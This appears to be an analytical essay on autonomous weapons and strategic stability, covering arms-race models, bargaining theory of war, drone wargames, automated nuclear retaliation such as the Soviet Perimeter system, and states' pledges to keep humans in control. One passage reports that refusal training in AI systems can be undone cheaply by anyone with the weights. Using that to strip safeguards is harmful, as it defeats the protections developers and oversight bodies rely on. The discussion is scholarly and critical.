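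Hardware still limits what a software update can do. No update will get a quadcopter with a half-hour battery to a capital 800 kilometres away, so Jervis's physical tests still work for short-range drones. They work badly for long-range, multi-purpose drones, the ones a neighbour has most reason to fear. The problem also extends beyond drones because, as Kallenborn points out, armed forces could in theory make virtually any platform autonomous.

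### Cheap swarms and cheap defences

The argument that autonomous systems favour the attacker rests largely on their numbers. Armed forces are developing swarms of cheap drones to overwhelm air defences and clear the way for expensive crewed aircraft. Autonomous vehicles could also carry supplies for an advance.

The defender has advantages too. A weapon that stays in one place needs no means of travel, and its designers know the ground it will cover, so Kallenborn expects defensive autonomous weapons to be cheaper than offensive ones. The side that holds the ground can also prepare it to confuse the attacker's machines. Image-recognition software trained on clear pictures of tanks may fail in fog, or when a tree hides half the tank. As an example of unreliability, Kallenborn cites the Uran-9, a Russian uncrewed combat vehicle that struggled in Syria to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away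 and could not use its sensors or weapons while moving. The Uran-9 is weak evidence about the long run, since it was immature and its remote control also worked badly.

It is also unclear whether AI favors attackers or defenders in computer networks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI would change each. It concludes that AI will help in some respects, hurt in others and leave the rest unchanged.

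Part of the disagreement may come from treating the offense-defense balance as fixed. In the models that Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) present in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, increased investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their model of software flaws illustrates the reversal. Suppose a defender's computers have 10 undiscovered flaws, and both sides search for them independently. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender misses. If each side finds one flaw, the defender misses nine out of ten, so the attacker can expect 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 usable flaws. If each side finds five, the attacker can expect 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If each finds nine, the figure falls back to 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, and once the defender has found all ten, the attacker has none to use.

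Much the same happens in a ground invasion. A thinly held front has weak points where an attacker can concentrate, but a larger army can cover the whole line. Partly because of the cost, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, along only part of its border, and in 1940 Germany went round it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better with twice the resources on both sides.

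The reversal happens only if the defender can eventually cover every route, which may be impossible against missiles. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time. On average, two out of 10 missiles get through, and 20 out of 100. The ship cannot solve this by firing ever more interceptors at once, because they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it "plausible but far from certain" that very large swarms will favour the defender. They add that their analysis matters less if the main defence against swarms is guns rather than other drones.

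If this is right, when two countries start building swarms, extra drones will at first help the attacker and only later help the defender. Nobody knows how long the dangerous early period would last.

### Richardson's equations, with numbers

Jervis explained why one state's weapons provoke another's, but he did not say how far the build-up would go. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, had written down a simple mathematical answer around the end of the First World War. If *x* and *y* are the armaments of two countries, then

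rate of change of *x* = *k* × *y* − *a* × *x* + *g*

and the other country has an equation of the same form. Here *k* is reaction, or how strongly a country arms in response to its rival's weapons. Restraint, *a*, comes from the expense and weariness of keeping up one's own forces. Grievance, *g*, is the hostility that would make a country arm even against a rival with no weapons at all.

Suppose two identical countries each have restraint (*a*) of 0.3, reaction (*k*) of 0.2 and grievance (*g*) of 1, with time in years and weapons in arbitrary units. If both are unarmed, each starts to arm at 1 unit a year. When both have 5 units, the rate is 0.2 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 + 1 = 0.5. When both have 10, it is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, and the race stops. The resting level for two identical countries is *g* / (*a* − *k*), which here is 1 / 0.1 = 10.

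If reaction rises to 0.25, the resting level is 1 / 0.05 = 20, so making both countries a quarter more reactive doubles their armaments. At 0.3 there is no resting level, and each country adds 1 unit a year indefinitely. Above 0.3 the build-up accelerates. The equations include no limit on the race, though in reality a treasury would run out of money or a war would break out.

Jervis thought Richardson's theory fitted the years before 1914 well, because states that expect short wars cannot wait for clear evidence that a rival is arming. Hidden software could have a similar effect. Suppose a government cannot tell what its neighbour's drones can do and, to be safe, plans as if there were five for every four it counts. Its reaction is still 0.2, but it responds to 1.25 times the real force, which is equivalent to a reaction of 0.25. If both governments do this, they end up with 20 units each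 instead of 10, although neither has become more hostile.

Smaller wars may also raise the reaction term by showing which weapons work. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge that such wars are likely to accelerate military competition in AI, and describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already sharing what they learn. They caution that their judgements are about the direction of an effect, not its size.

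If maintaining autonomous forces takes less money and fewer lives, this would affect restraint instead, perhaps lowering it from 0.3 to 0.25. With reaction still at 0.2, the countries would again settle at 20.

Faster reactions alone do not necessarily make an arms race larger. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) points out that the classical model dates from an era when arms races took years, and that it treats reactions as instantaneous. But adding a delay to the basic equations does not change the level at which the countries settle. If software doubled reaction, restraint and grievance together, the countries would also settle at the same level, in half the time. Quick updates make a race larger if they increase reaction more than restraint.

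Richardson was vague about what the terms in his arms race model referred to, and Smith, in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, regards this as both a strength and a weakness. Analysts can apply the model to many situations, but they cannot test it until they decide what to measure. For autonomous forces, it is not obvious whether to measure the number of drones, spending or the quality of the code.

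### Simulated races for autonomy

*Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a thesis written with the Dutch research organisation TNO, makes some of these choices explicit in a computer model. The model adds budgets, staff, purchasing delays and technical progress to an earlier computer version of Richardson's equations. The results also appeared in a NATO journal as *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024).

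The model has two imaginary countries. The leading state has the bigger economy, better technology and faster purchasing, while its rival is poorer but growing faster. The leading state also has stricter ethical standards, which in the model means it needs more operators for its autonomous systems and trains them for longer. Either country may overestimate or underestimate the other's forces by about 25 per cent.

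Wilmes and van Waas ran 5,000 simulations of 30 years each, with different starting conditions. They counted an arms race whenever a country's defence spending rose by more than 50% within five years. The winner was the country whose autonomous forces had the higher total effectiveness at the end.

| Policy | Runs with an arms race | Races won by the leading state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% |
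| Both accept a limit on autonomy | 29% | 12% |
| The leading state obstructs its rival | 10% | 87% |
| Each obstructs the other | 0% | No races |

Their abstract says that most runs led to arms races, but the results put the share at about 40 per cent.

The limit was level five on a ten-level scale, at which a machine carries out its own suggestion only after a human approves. It made races less common, but since neither country could pull ahead through better autonomy, they competed by building more machines. The rival could do so more cheaply because it needed fewer operators. Wilmes and van Waas conclude that such a limit may be counterproductive. This is fair advice to a leading state that wants to keep its lead, but a fall in arms races from 40 to 29 per cent is an improvement for anyone who mainly wants fewer of them. The simulated countries also obeyed the limit, whereas Wilmes doubts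 that real ones could enforce it, given what she calls the "uncountable nature of autonomy".

The success of obstruction in the model deserves more suspicion, because the model leaves out war, diplomacy and the costs of lost trade. Obstruction means cutting off the rival's money, computer chips and scientists, and the examples include assassination. In the model, a rival whose scientists are killed cannot respond by attacking, so the model cannot show that sabotage keeps the peace.

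The percentages are shares of the conditions that Wilmes and van Waas chose to simulate, so they are not forecasts for the United States and China. The model also does not distinguish offensive from defensive forces, a distinction Jervis considered crucial. Wilmes and van Waas remark that structural realism applies in their model, but they built the security dilemma into it, so this is not independent support for the theory. Their most useful result is that arms races were more common when the two countries reacted quickly to each other, as one would expect from Richardson's equations.

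### Can a state show restraint?

If governments arm partly because they overestimate one another, a state might reassure its rival by revealing what its weapons will not do. It could publish its rules, as the United States does with Directive 3000.09, but this is easy to do and so proves little. It could invite foreign officers to an exercise in which operators approve every shot, though the drones might run different software the next day. Handing over the code would greatly weaken its drones, because a rival that knows how a drone recognises a radar can work out how to fool it. The rival would also still have to trust that it had seen the code the drones actually use.

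Limits inside AI systems are also easy to remove. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that developers can train a system to refuse certain requests, but that anyone with access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can undo that training with little effort. A suspicious government would also want proof that no other system existed in secret, which is even harder to provide.

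Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a tamper-resistant processor to an AI chip so that other countries could verify claims about the chip's behaviour. Because each bloc would fear backdoors in the other's design, each might supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would watch the factories and test perhaps one finished device in a thousand. Testing at that rate would give them a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

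The scheme would be burdensome and fits drones poorly. Aarne and Petrie focus on the most powerful AI chips. They accept that small amounts of computing power would probably escape control, and a drone can find a target using only a small amount.

When a state cannot prove that it is harmless, it can try to make its promise costly to fake. Patell and Guest examine several ways of doing this. They are concerned with a future United States whose AI could threaten other countries' survival, but the reasoning also applies to lesser weapons:

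- Tying hands means making a public promise, so that breaking it damages the state's reputation.
- Sunk costs are paid at once, for example by scrapping a squadron of long-range drones.
- Instalment costs continue whatever the state does later, such as the bill for permanent foreign inspectors.
- Reducible costs are paid in advance and recovered through good behaviour, like money that a third party holds and returns if the state keeps its word.

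Sunk and instalment costs are poor evidence of restraint when the stakes are high. A state that plans to attack later also wants to look harmless now, and may gain more from looking harmless than a peaceful state does, so it will bear the same costs. The prospect of a damaged reputation or a lost deposit makes attacking less attractive, but it will stop a determined aggressor only if the loss would exceed the expected gain. Even if today's leaders are sincere, their successors may not be.

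Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether it faces a serious threat, because a little reassurance may be enough. This probably describes most drone disputes better than a contest over AI that could dominate the world. With drones, a state would usually gain less by cheating, so a moderate penalty could be convincing.

Visible limits on hardware would probably reassure a neighbour more than promises about software. Under the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. Each found it harder to attack the other, and both could count ships and see fortresses. The limits lasted for more than a decade before Japan abandoned them in the 1930s. A modern government could base its long-range drones far from the border, or give its border drones such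 small fuel tanks that no software update could send them deep into a neighbour's territory. Either measure would sacrifice useful capability. Wilmes and van Waas also doubt that agreed limits on numbers would work, because armed forces can quickly adapt civilian products.

A government can also react less strongly without convincing anybody of its good intentions. Suppose that one country in Richardson's equations has a reaction of 0.4 and the other 0.2, with restraint and grievance as before. They settle at 70 and 50 units. If the calmer country cuts its reaction to 0.1, they settle at 14 and 8. Both have far fewer weapons, but the calmer country's strength has fallen from 71 per cent of its rival's to 57 per cent. Its 8 units may be enough to hold off 14 if defence has the advantage, but if attack does, the calmer country has made itself easier to conquer.

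## Whether cheaper fighting makes war more likely

An arms race need not end in war, but many people expect autonomous weapons to bring more wars. They reason that a government that can attack with machines instead of soldiers will lose fewer of its own people, and so has one less reason to hold back. This argument leaves out the enemy's response, since the enemy can also buy machines and can negotiate.

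### Why a low price does not explain a war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two players dividing $100. If they cannot agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. These splits form the bargaining range. If machines cut each player's cost to $10, fighting is worth $40 and the range shrinks to splits between $40 and $60. Some range remains as long as fighting costs anything.

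To explain a war, one has to show what stops the two sides from finding a settlement in the range or sticking to it. Fearon considers three possibilities:

- **Private information.** Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff. Before their war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese could not simply announce how good their army was, because the Russians would not have believed them, and explaining their plan of attack would have ruined it.
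- **A commitment problem.** Both sides would accept a deal, but at least one will have a reason to break it later, and under anarchy nobody can force it to comply.
- **An indivisible stake.** Two princes cannot share a throne. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, since governments can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, and Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems.

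Military software adds to the private information, since revealing a drone's code, like revealing the Japanese plan, would weaken it.

### A worked example

Suppose states A and B dispute a divisible province worth 1 to each of them. A has an even chance of winning a war. A demands a share of the province, and B must either accept or fight.

War would cost A a fraction *a* of the province's value and B a fraction *c*. Only B knows *c*, but A knows that it is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum *C*, set here at 0.4.

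Call the amount that A demands beyond an even split *d*. If B accepts, it keeps 0.5 − *d*. If it fights, it can expect 0.5 − *c*. B therefore fights whenever *c* is smaller than *d*, and the chance of this is *d* / *C*. A gets 0.5 + *d* if B gives in and expects 0.5 − *a* if B fights, so A's average result is

(1 − *d*/*C*) × (0.5 + *d*) + (*d*/*C*) × (0.5 − *a*) = 0.5 + *d* − *d*(*d* + *a*)/*C*

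A larger demand brings A more if B gives in, but makes B less likely to do so. The average is highest where its slope, 1 − (2*d* + *a*)/*C*, is zero, which gives *d* = (*C* − *a*)/2. Dividing by *C* gives the result:

chance of war = (*C* − *a*) / (2*C*)

If war costs A 0.15, A's best demand is 0.625 of the province, and the chance of war is 0.25 / 0.8, or 31 per cent. A could reduce the risk to 12.5 per cent by demanding only 0.55, but its average result would fall from 0.539 to 0.525, so a rational government will make the larger demand and accept a substantial risk of a war that it does not want.

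| Case | A's cost | B's highest cost | A's demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 31% |
| Robots cut A's cost by two-thirds | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 44% |
| Both sides' costs halve | 0.075 | 0.20 | 0.5625 | 31% |
| Only B's cost halves | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.525 | 12.5% |

When only A has robots, war costs it less, so it demands more and B refuses more often. If only B's costs fall, the risk of war falls. When both sides' costs halve, B is more willing to fight over any given demand, but A knows this and asks for less. The risk returns to exactly 31 per cent, so the two states fight as often as before, but each war does half the damage.

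In this model, whose costs fall matters far more than how far they fall. Robots are dangerous when they belong to the state making demands, but can keep the peace when they belong to the state that has to answer those demands. The formula also shows how new disputes can turn violent. If *a* is at least as large as *C*, A asks for no more than an even split and runs no risk of war. Costs are measured relative to the value of the stake, so *a* is normally high in a minor quarrel. Robots can bring it below *C*, making a quarrel that A would once have left alone worth risking war over.

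The percentages assume that all of B's possible costs are equally likely. Fearon proves more generally that, for a wide range of assumptions, some risk of war remains if A's own cost is small enough. The model allows only one demand, with no counter-offers, and treats each state as a unitary actor. The formula does not include A's chance of winning, so better weapons that save no lives would lead A to demand more without making war more likely, unless A was already demanding nearly everything. The model also cannot predict which crisis will end in war. Gartzke, a political scientist, argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that explaining a single war on Fearon's terms is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

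When there is a commitment problem, cheaper fighting can make war more likely even if both sides save equally. Suppose each state would win 60 per cent of the time if it struck first and 40 per cent if it struck second. If war costs each side the equivalent of 0.15 of the province, each will refrain from attacking only if it has at least 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 of the province, so they can share it peacefully. If the cost halves to 0.075, each needs at least 0.525, and the two shares add up to more than the whole province. Both would still prefer an even split to war, but neither could trust the other not to attack first.

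Fearon doubts that this extreme case happens often. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of striking first, he finds no sign that they reasoned this way. He thinks such advantages are more likely to narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve. He considers preventive war more common. In a preventive war, a declining state attacks because its rival could not be held to any bargain struck today once it grew stronger. The declining state is more likely to attack if it expects to lose a lot of power and if fighting now would take few lives and little money. A government watching its neighbour pull ahead in autonomous weapons could be in this position.

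### Do machines replace human losses or move them?

The worked example assumes that B does not respond when A's robots save its soldiers. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, argues that B would look for someone else to hurt. For most of history, an army could not do harm without exposing its own people to harm. If one side fights with machines, destroying them won't change its government's mind, since factories will replace them. To do harm that matters to that government, the enemy has to attack leaders, allies or civilians, through terrorism or bombing. Gartzke recalls that the Somali warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid got American forces out of Mogadishu by killing 18 Americans. With no Americans on the battlefield, someone in Aidid's position would have to attack Americans elsewhere.

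In the worked example, if attacks on A's cities pushed its cost of war back up from 0.05 to 0.12, the chance of war would fall from 44 to 35 per cent, but only if A's leaders had foreseen the attacks. Leaders who expect a bloodless war will still make the larger demand, which carries the higher risk of war, and their country will bear the full cost if war comes.

A war between two robot armies would raise the same problem. Gartzke compares it with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation and citizens counted as dead walk into disintegration booths. That war measures how much each side will suffer, but not how well it can fight. A robot war would show whose machines are better but reveal little about what either side would sacrifice, so the loser may build new robots rather than concede. In 1991, bombing wrecked much of Iraq without persuading Saddam Hussein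 to leave Kuwait. Gartzke therefore expects wars to become more frequent but less decisive. In Fearon's terms, fighting that causes little human suffering is a poor way for governments to reveal their private information.

He also expects machines to make occupation attractive again. Holding down a hostile population takes many soldiers, which helped make conquest unprofitable in the twentieth century. Patrolling robots might do it for less money.

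Nobody has fought a war without human combatants, so Gartzke has to argue from analogies. The most persuasive is the bombing of the Second World War. Britain and the United States had invested in bombers partly to avoid another slaughter in the trenches, but the crews could rarely hit military targets, and the Allies ended up killing enormous numbers of civilians. That was a total war, however, and a government that loses a few robots in a minor border dispute may simply give up. Gartzke is also inconsistent about the number of wars. He first predicts more frequent conflict, but later writes that automation will mainly relocate it, bringing peace to some places and force to others that used to be marginal. The later version fits the bargaining model better, since an enemy that is sure to lose should make concessions rather than fight.

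### Selling a war at home

Fearon set aside one explanation of war, that the leaders who order it enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Liberal theorists since Kant have expected those citizens to restrain their leaders.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) argues that autonomous weapons weaken this restraint. A government that loses fewer soldiers faces less anger at home, so it can more easily win support for attacking a weak country. It can also more easily start a small clash with an equal, and that clash may grow. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that the weapons obey military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. It argues that better engineering would make aggression even easier, because more capable weapons replace more soldiers.

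They want governments to keep people on the battlefield by not deploying combat units made up entirely of machines, partly so that the side that starts a war still risks its own soldiers' lives. Any minister would find it hard to tell a soldier's parents that their child was there to keep the war unpopular. The paper does not test its position, and its central claim depends on how much casualties reduce voters' support.

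Research on whether robotic weapons make war more likely is mixed. In a study of drones, the political scientist Lin-Greenberg cites work showing that American presidents, security officials and the public are readier to send drones than crewed aircraft, and that casualties can erode support for leaders who backed a war. He also cites studies in which the public cared more about an operation's aim and chances of success than about casualties. If those studies are right, reducing casualties with robots will not win public support for a war that people think is wrong or unwinnable. Voters may also object to the weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report a survey from 2020 and 2021 in which about 61 per cent of adults across 28 countries opposed fully autonomous weapons.

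Kant's argument also applies to the burdens of war other than deaths. Voters face higher taxes, lost trade and enemy retaliation. Robots do not remove these burdens and, if Gartzke is right, they increase retaliation. But taxes fall on people gradually and retaliation may come years later, while a soldier's funeral is reported in the local newspaper the same week. Robots seem likely to weaken restraint most in small, distant operations against opponents who cannot retaliate.

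This does not necessarily threaten the democratic peace, the observation that democracies have very rarely fought one another. Democracies have often fought other kinds of state, even though soldiers' deaths hurt voters just as much in those wars, so the burdens of war that Kant described cannot be the whole explanation. If democracies keep the peace because they trust one another's institutions or regard one another as legitimate, robots should make little difference. More speculatively, Gartzke worries that machines could undermine democracy itself, because rulers who could use cheap robots for repression would have less need of their people's cooperation.

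In liberal theory, voters also help make threats believable. A leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down may lose support at home, a loss political scientists call an audience cost. A bluffing leader would be reluctant to risk that loss, so the other side has some reason to believe a public threat. Fearon lists four other common ways to send a message that a bluffing leader would be reluctant to send: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and supporting troops in a foreign country.

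A leader who backs down faces an audience cost only if an audience notices and cares. If a president sends only drones to a disputed coast and later recalls them, no families have spent months worrying about relatives, and if the mission was secret, there may be no reaction at all. That makes it easier to retreat from a crisis, but it also gives the opponent less reason to take the deployment seriously. However, voters may punish a broken promise because it humiliates the country, in which case it matters little whether the leader promised to send soldiers or machines.

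### When the casualty is a machine

Risking fewer lives also affects what happens after the first shot. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) proposed that drones limit escalation because leaders feel less need to retaliate when one is lost. He tested this on 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams that each acted as a US military planning cell. Each team had 30 minutes to respond to a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan, which were in a territorial dispute. Katunia had used a missile to shoot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage had landed in Katunia.

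Lin-Greenberg told four teams that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed plane whose four airmen had died. Everything else in the scenario was the same.

| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed plane lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a recovery operation | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
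| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone joked about it. "Where do you bury the survivors?" asked one officer. They still wanted to respond because they thought ignoring the attack would invite another. One team moved its flights away from the border, while others proposed protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. The mood was different on the teams that lost a crew, where an Army colonel declared that "the gloves are off". But these teams mostly discussed how to prevent the next attack and tried to limit the damage. One chose to hit a single missile site from friendly airspace.

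Seven games are very few, though the split is sharp. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever they lost, chance would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose among five responses, from doing nothing to a limited air strike. On average they favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot had been rescued, so they were not reacting only to deaths.

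The crewed plane also cost more, about $17 million compared with about $4 million for the Predator. Price probably does not explain the result, because the teams that lost a crew never mentioned money. The bigger problems are that all the players were American, none had to face voters, and Katunia never fired back. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a country keeps losing drones, especially if it has only a few.

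Events outside the laboratory fit the same pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. On 20 June 2019, amid high tension with the United States, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone," and added that a crew would have made a big difference. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the lack of a wider war to the aircraft being a drone.

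That claim is probably too strong. By Trump's account, American forces were ready to strike Iran, and he stopped them after asking how many people would die. The likely Iranian deaths therefore mattered as well as the absence of American ones. Leaders have also held back after losing people. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 men, the United States assembled a large force but did not attack.

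States also seem more willing to shoot at drones than at crewed aircraft. In 2025 Russia repeatedly flew drones into the territory of NATO countries, which typically tried to shoot them down, according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to attack a rival's drones. In his 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, he therefore warns of moral hazard, in which leaders take more risks because they expect to lose less.

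Whether drones make war more likely overall depends on how often they are shot down and how likely each shootdown is to start a serious fight. Suppose two countries have two shootdowns of crewed aircraft in a decade, each with a 10 per cent chance of starting a serious fight. If they switch to drones and the chance falls to 2 per cent per shootdown, ten shootdowns in a decade would produce the same expected number of fights, and more than ten would raise it. Nobody has measured the real figures.

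The drones in the wargames and in the 2015 and 2019 incidents were not highly autonomous. People flew or supervised them and used them for surveillance. A government that lost an autonomous drone would probably show the same restraint, since it too would have lost only a machine. But an autonomous weapon can also shoot, and if one brought down a crewed plane, the victim's government might not be so restrained. In Lin-Greenberg's games, all three teams that lost four airmen in a downed plane chose to strike.

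## Deterrence and signalling when machines carry out threats

In Lin-Greenberg's war games, officers who lost only a drone held back, which helps keep a crisis small. But deterrence depends on rivals expecting a painful response to an attack. Autonomous systems could strengthen that expectation by carrying out threats that a human leader might abandon. They could also weaken it, because a government that sends machines to a threatened border has less to lose there than one that sends soldiers.

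### The steering wheel and the cliff edge

Kavka's toxin puzzle shows that a nuclear threat is weak because, when the time comes to retaliate, there is no longer any reason to do it. Thomas Schelling suggested two ways around this problem, and *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies both to machines.

A government can give up its freedom to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to, provided she saw him do it.

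A government can also make a threat that "leaves something to chance". Schelling imagined two mountaineers tied to the same rope. Neither can believably threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can edge towards the drop until a fatal slip becomes quite likely, and his companion may give in.

Even a small chance of nuclear war can be enough to make a government give in. Suppose it would lose 10 units by giving in and 1,000 in a nuclear war. It does better to give in once standing firm carries more than a 1 per cent chance of war, since 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The threatening government can let the danger rise that far without ever deciding to start a war, but it has to live with the same danger itself.

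Governments had ways to commit themselves to threats before they had capable software. They made public threats that would embarrass them if they backed down, put missiles on hair-trigger alert, and gave officers the authority to launch, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in some circumstances. Barring a mechanical failure, though, a person still had to choose to fire. A program that launches when its sensors report an attack does so whether or not retaliation is still worthwhile, unless somebody has programmed it to check. It resembles a pump that the volunteer in Kavka's toxin puzzle sets today to pour the toxin down his throat tomorrow. Because sensors and software sometimes fail, the program also creates a risk of a war that nobody chose. Automation therefore seems to combine Schelling's two solutions, committing in advance and leaving something to chance.

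An automated threat deters nobody unless the other side knows about it and believes it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but fails to announce it in time. In *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), the political scientist James Johnson compares automation that a state cannot demonstrate to its rival with playing chicken "drunk, blind, and without a steering wheel", a phrase he takes from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn.

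Announcing the machine only partly solves the problem, because a rival cannot see whether a launch program is running or whether its owner has kept a hidden override. An owner with a secret override would get the deterrent effect without most of the danger, so a sensible rival should suspect that one exists. In a game of chicken, a driver can prove commitment by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but if both drivers do so at the same moment, neither can avoid the crash.

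### What the extra certainty costs

Suppose a government's rivals see a 50 per cent chance that it would retaliate after a nuclear attack, and automation would raise their estimate to 95 per cent, but the automatic system has a 1 per cent chance each year of going off by mistake. The chance of at least one false activation in 30 years is then 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰). If two rivals install such systems, and the systems fail independently, the chance rises to 45 per cent. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent would reduce the 30-year risk for a single country to about 3 per cent.

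Raising the probability of retaliation from 50 to 95 per cent adds less deterrence than it seems to. At 50 per cent, an attacker already holds back unless it values the prize at more than half of what retaliation would destroy. The increase therefore deters only attackers that value the prize at between 50 and 95 per cent of that loss, and it is hard to think of a prize that a government would value at half its cities.

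Automation would matter more if an attacker expected to kill the leadership before anyone could order retaliation. Without automation, the chance of retaliation might then be close to zero. In a 2019 article that Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued on these grounds that the United States might need an automated response, since hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time to react. Even then, a system that goes off by mistake once a century on average is worth having only if it prevents more than one equally destructive attack a century.

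The 1 per cent is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the real rate, because there have been no nuclear wars on which to test or train such a system. Earlier false alarms give cause for concern. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signalled that American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the system had malfunctioned and did not report an attack to his superiors. If a program had been set to launch on warning, there would have been no officer to question the alarm. A program that waited for nuclear explosions would not have responded to this particular alarm, and the Soviet Union did build something of that kind.

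### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Schwartz and Horowitz write that someone first had to switch Perimeter on. It then monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions with a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. If it detected one and then could not reach the leadership, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

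In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz notes that accounts differ about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, the system would contact the General Staff and, if nobody answered, hand authority to local commanders and fire rockets that would broadcast the launch order. Horowitz adds that the American system for sending launch orders was also automated once a human had activated it.

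In the most common account, Perimeter automated the detection of an attack and the transfer of authority, but left a person to decide whether to fire. That person would have been a junior officer, cut off from everyone, with a machine indicating that Moscow had been destroyed. He might well have fired, but he could have refused. Perimeter is therefore a weaker precedent for automating launch decisions than *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests.

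Perimeter also did not work like Schelling's steering wheel, because the Soviet government kept it secret. It could still have given Soviet leaders less reason to launch in a hurry after a doubtful warning, if they trusted that retaliation would follow even if they were killed.

### Promises to keep people in control

Seven nuclear-armed states have said that people will, or should, control the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements.

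| State | Assurance |
|---|---|
| United States | In May 2026 it repeated that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia | In its report to the 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it said that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" |
| China | In November 2024 it affirmed, jointly with the United States, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; a 2025 white paper says that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" |
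| United Kingdom | In 2022 it promised human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it makes of AI |
| France | In 2022 it promised, with Britain and the United States, human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| India | In February 2026 it said that decisions on nuclear weapons will stay under human control |
| Pakistan | It supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it |

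The list contains no such assurance from North Korea or Israel.

The promises differ in what they cover. The American and French wording includes the actions that inform a decision, such as the warning and analysis that a president sees, while India's covers only the decision itself. A leader who ordered a nuclear launch because an AI system had reported an attack would arguably keep India's promise, even if nobody had checked the report. The states have not agreed on common definitions, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) also finds national positions unclear.

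Horowitz gives a reason to expect most of these governments to keep their word. Leaders generally want to control escalation themselves, so they dislike binding themselves in advance, and a state that is confident it could strike back after an attack gains little from a risky machine. This weakens Schelling's logic, or at least the idea that many leaders would follow it fully. It also suggests that the danger lies with states that are less sure they could strike back. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Johnson names North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps China as states that may feel insecure enough to consider it.

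### Testing automated threats on voters and MPs

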